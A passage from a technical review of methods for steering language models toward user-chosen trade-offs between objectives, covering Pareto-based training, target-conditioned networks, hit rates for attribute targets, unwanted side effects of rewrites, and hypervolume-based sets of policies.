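The rule with *p* = 2 gives the best weighted sum if the front is a quarter circle. The rule with *p* = ∞ assumes that every score can reach its maximum at once. Neither rule uses the measured front. Both did better than the linear rule, probably because the model gives middling answers when asked for middling scores. Yang and colleagues chose *p* = ∞ for its simplicity. Under that rule, a user with equal weights asks for the maximum on every score. In the running example, no answer scores (1, 1), and the method doesn't determine whether the model would respond with A, B or C.

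RiC achieved better measured trade-offs than rewarded soups and ordinary weighted-sum training. It took about 153 GPU hours, compared with 1,477 for training separate models at five weight settings.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, use the user's weights to choose the training answers. They draw a line from the ideal point, which combines the highest score on each reward, towards

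*W* = *r*_min + *w* × (*r*_max − *r*_min),

calculated separately for each reward. They then train on the answers closest to this line, taken from those on or near the Pareto front. With equal weights in the running example, the line runs from (1, 1) through (0.5, 0.5) and B lies on it. B remains the closest undominated answer for thoroughness weights between about 0.27 and 0.73. Selecting answers by their weighted sum at equal weights would instead choose A and C, and the model would learn a mixture of essays and single lines.

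Gu and colleagues report better results than five other methods on two tasks. But they train a separate model for each preference, so a user can't set a new preference without more training. They also compare scores across the whole dataset, so an answer may be near the Pareto front only because its prompt was easy.

### Targets for tasks with several steps

Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022), in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, condition an agent on the total rewards it should collect. For each step of a past episode, they record the state, the number of steps left and the rewards the agent collected from then on. A network learns to predict the agent's action from this record. A user then names the totals they want and the number of steps. After each step, the system updates the target by subtracting the reward received, so the network is always given the rewards still to be collected.

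During training, the algorithm picks an undominated result it has already achieved, raises the target for one objective by up to one standard deviation, and tries to reach it. In Deep Sea Treasure, where weighted sums find only two of the ten treasures, the best run found all ten. The reported average and spread of the errors are consistent with five runs in which four were perfect and one missed part of the front.

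The network is reliable only for targets close to results it has already achieved. This is easy to handle for a submarine that always starts in the same place, because the user can choose a target from a list of past results. But a language model's achievable levels are different for every prompt.

### How often do answers hit the target?

Dong and colleagues tested SteerLM on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. With toxicity set to 0, 3, 6 and 9, an independent classifier that scores toxicity from 0 to 1 gave averages of 0.063, 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104. Toxicity rose with each setting, but more than half of the increase came between 0 and 3, and the highest setting still produced mostly mild answers. Humour changed more abruptly. When asked for a joke, the model said it didn't know any at humour settings of 6 or lower, but told one at 9.

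A range is easier to hit than an exact level. In *Multi-Attribute Constraint Satisfaction via Language Model Rewriting*, Baheti, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) divided sentiment and complexity into five ranges each and asked models to rewrite 250 customer reviews to fit each of the 25 combinations, with five attempts per target.

| Model | Targets hit |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B with ten examples in the prompt | 47.8% |
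| Llama 3 8B with ten examples in the prompt | 59.4% |
| Small model trained on randomly chosen rewrites | 77.4% |
| Small model trained on a balanced choice of rewrites | 82.8% |
| Best version of the small model | 85.5% |

The small model has 1.1 billion parameters, so training for the task mattered more than size. Most of the available rewrites changed only one attribute, and choosing a more balanced set raised the hit rate by five percentage points. The best version also keeps the original review in the prompt and accepts a rewrite only if it is closer to the target than the previous one.

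Combinations of two extremes, such as very negative and very complex, were harder to hit, partly because Baheti and colleagues used outer ranges half as wide as the inner ones. A combination of two extremes therefore covers a quarter of the area of a central one.

### Changes nobody asked for

A rewrite can hit its target on one quality and make an unwanted change to another. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured this in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, using four qualities that a program can calculate: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each request asked for changes to up to three of them, using words such as "slightly" and "much", and the others were supposed to stay the same.

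They split the error into two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. Orthogonality, which measures side effects, is the movement at right angles to the request, divided by the total movement. Suppose a user asks for reading difficulty to rise by 0.4 with no change in formality, and the model raises both by 0.2. Miscalibration is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and orthogonality is 0.2/0.28 = 0.71.

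Llama 3.3 70B had the fewest side effects, but its median orthogonality was still 0.718, so it typically moved about as far away from the requested direction as along it. Its median distance from the target was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for randomly chosen levels. Larger models were better calibrated but had nearly as many side effects as smaller ones. Requests that went against common patterns were harder. The median error was 0.535 when difficulty and formality had to move in opposite directions and 0.404 when they had to move together. The tests covered models up to GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, so newer ones may do better.

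Chang and colleagues sampled four answers from a small Llama model and kept the one closest to the target. This lowered the median error to 0.404, below that of any larger model with one attempt, so the small model could produce good answers but rarely did. More detailed prompts improved calibration but did not fix the side effects.

Reinforcement learning helped more. In a simpler test with two qualities, it lowered the average error from 0.300 to 0.119, but average orthogonality, which measures side effects, rose slightly from 0.147 to 0.160. The untrained model had an unfair advantage on side effects because it copied the original text unchanged for 13% of requests. Chang and colleagues also report that training removed the difference in side effects between requests that follow the usual pattern and requests that oppose it. This was mostly because orthogonality rose from 0.216 to 0.322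 for requests that follow the pattern, while it fell only from 0.330 to 0.317 for those that oppose it.

The training reward mattered too. Rewarding the model only for calibration more than doubled its side effects, and rewarding it only for avoiding side effects made calibration much worse. A developer who trains on targets should therefore include in the reward the qualities that the user wants to leave unchanged. Any such list will still miss some side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares steered and unsteered models on the same prompts for fluency, general abilities and safety.

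In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) sampled an output from a model and asked people to make the same model reproduce it, so every target was certain to be possible. People did poorly with both image generators and language models. For image models, a different steering mechanism built with reinforcement learning more than doubled performance, so much of the difficulty came from the original controls.

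### Making targets safer to use

A developer can combine the two approaches to avoid the worst failures. The system first writes a few drafts and scores them to find out roughly what this prompt allows. It then uses the achievement function to pick the best draft for the user's target, and requests that draft's levels if it needs more answers like it. A user who asked for (0.3, 0.3) would get B instead of D, and one who asked for (0.9, 0.9) would get B instead of an unpredictable result. If the drafts never include the right combination, this doesn't help, and the developer needs more varied training data.

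Unclear scales are a harder problem to fix. "At most 200 words" has an obvious meaning, but few people know what humour at 7 or a helpfulness score of 1.5 looks like, and the levels people state are subject to the same biases as the weights they state. A developer can show a sample answer for each of several levels, or let the user supply a sample. *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes Mancelle-3B, a model that developers can steer with signals computed from examples or from a description of the concept they want.

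### Showing several answers

Users don't have to state levels at all if they can choose from a varied set of answers. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, train several policies together, five by default, to cover different trade-offs. The policies share most of one network, so they need little more memory than a single model. For two policies with scores (*a*₁, *b*₁) and (*a*₂, *b*₂), the training objective is the area they jointly dominate:

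*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ − min(*a*₁, *a*₂) × min(*b*₁, *b*₂).

Subtracting the overlap discourages the policies from becoming alike. Mukherjee and colleagues report better fronts than RiC's. But they calculate the area from how likely each policy is to write highly rated training answers, so a larger area doesn't guarantee higher scores for new answers.

The set may also leave out the answer a user wants. If the area is measured from (0, 0), A and C cover no area, so the best pair has to include B. If it is measured from (−1, −1), A and C cover an area of 3 while A and B cover 2.56, so the best pair leaves B out. The method has a tunable constant that moves the starting corner like this. With three policies, the best set includes B from either corner.

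Reading several answers takes time, which the reader in the lift doesn't have. Miettinen and Hakanen warn that comparing many options overloads people, especially when there are more than two qualities and no simple way to plot them. The reference point method shows one more option than there are qualities, so it would show three options for two qualities such as thoroughness and brevity.

Users may need to choose only occasionally, because the scores of the answer they pick can serve as the next target. Suppose the third user picks B, which scores (0.4, 0.4), and the next prompt allows answers that score (1, 0.2), (0.6, 0.5) and (0.1, 1). With B's scores as the target, the achievement function selects (0.6, 0.5), which is better than B on both qualities, while a model trained only to match target levels would still aim for (0.4, 0.4).
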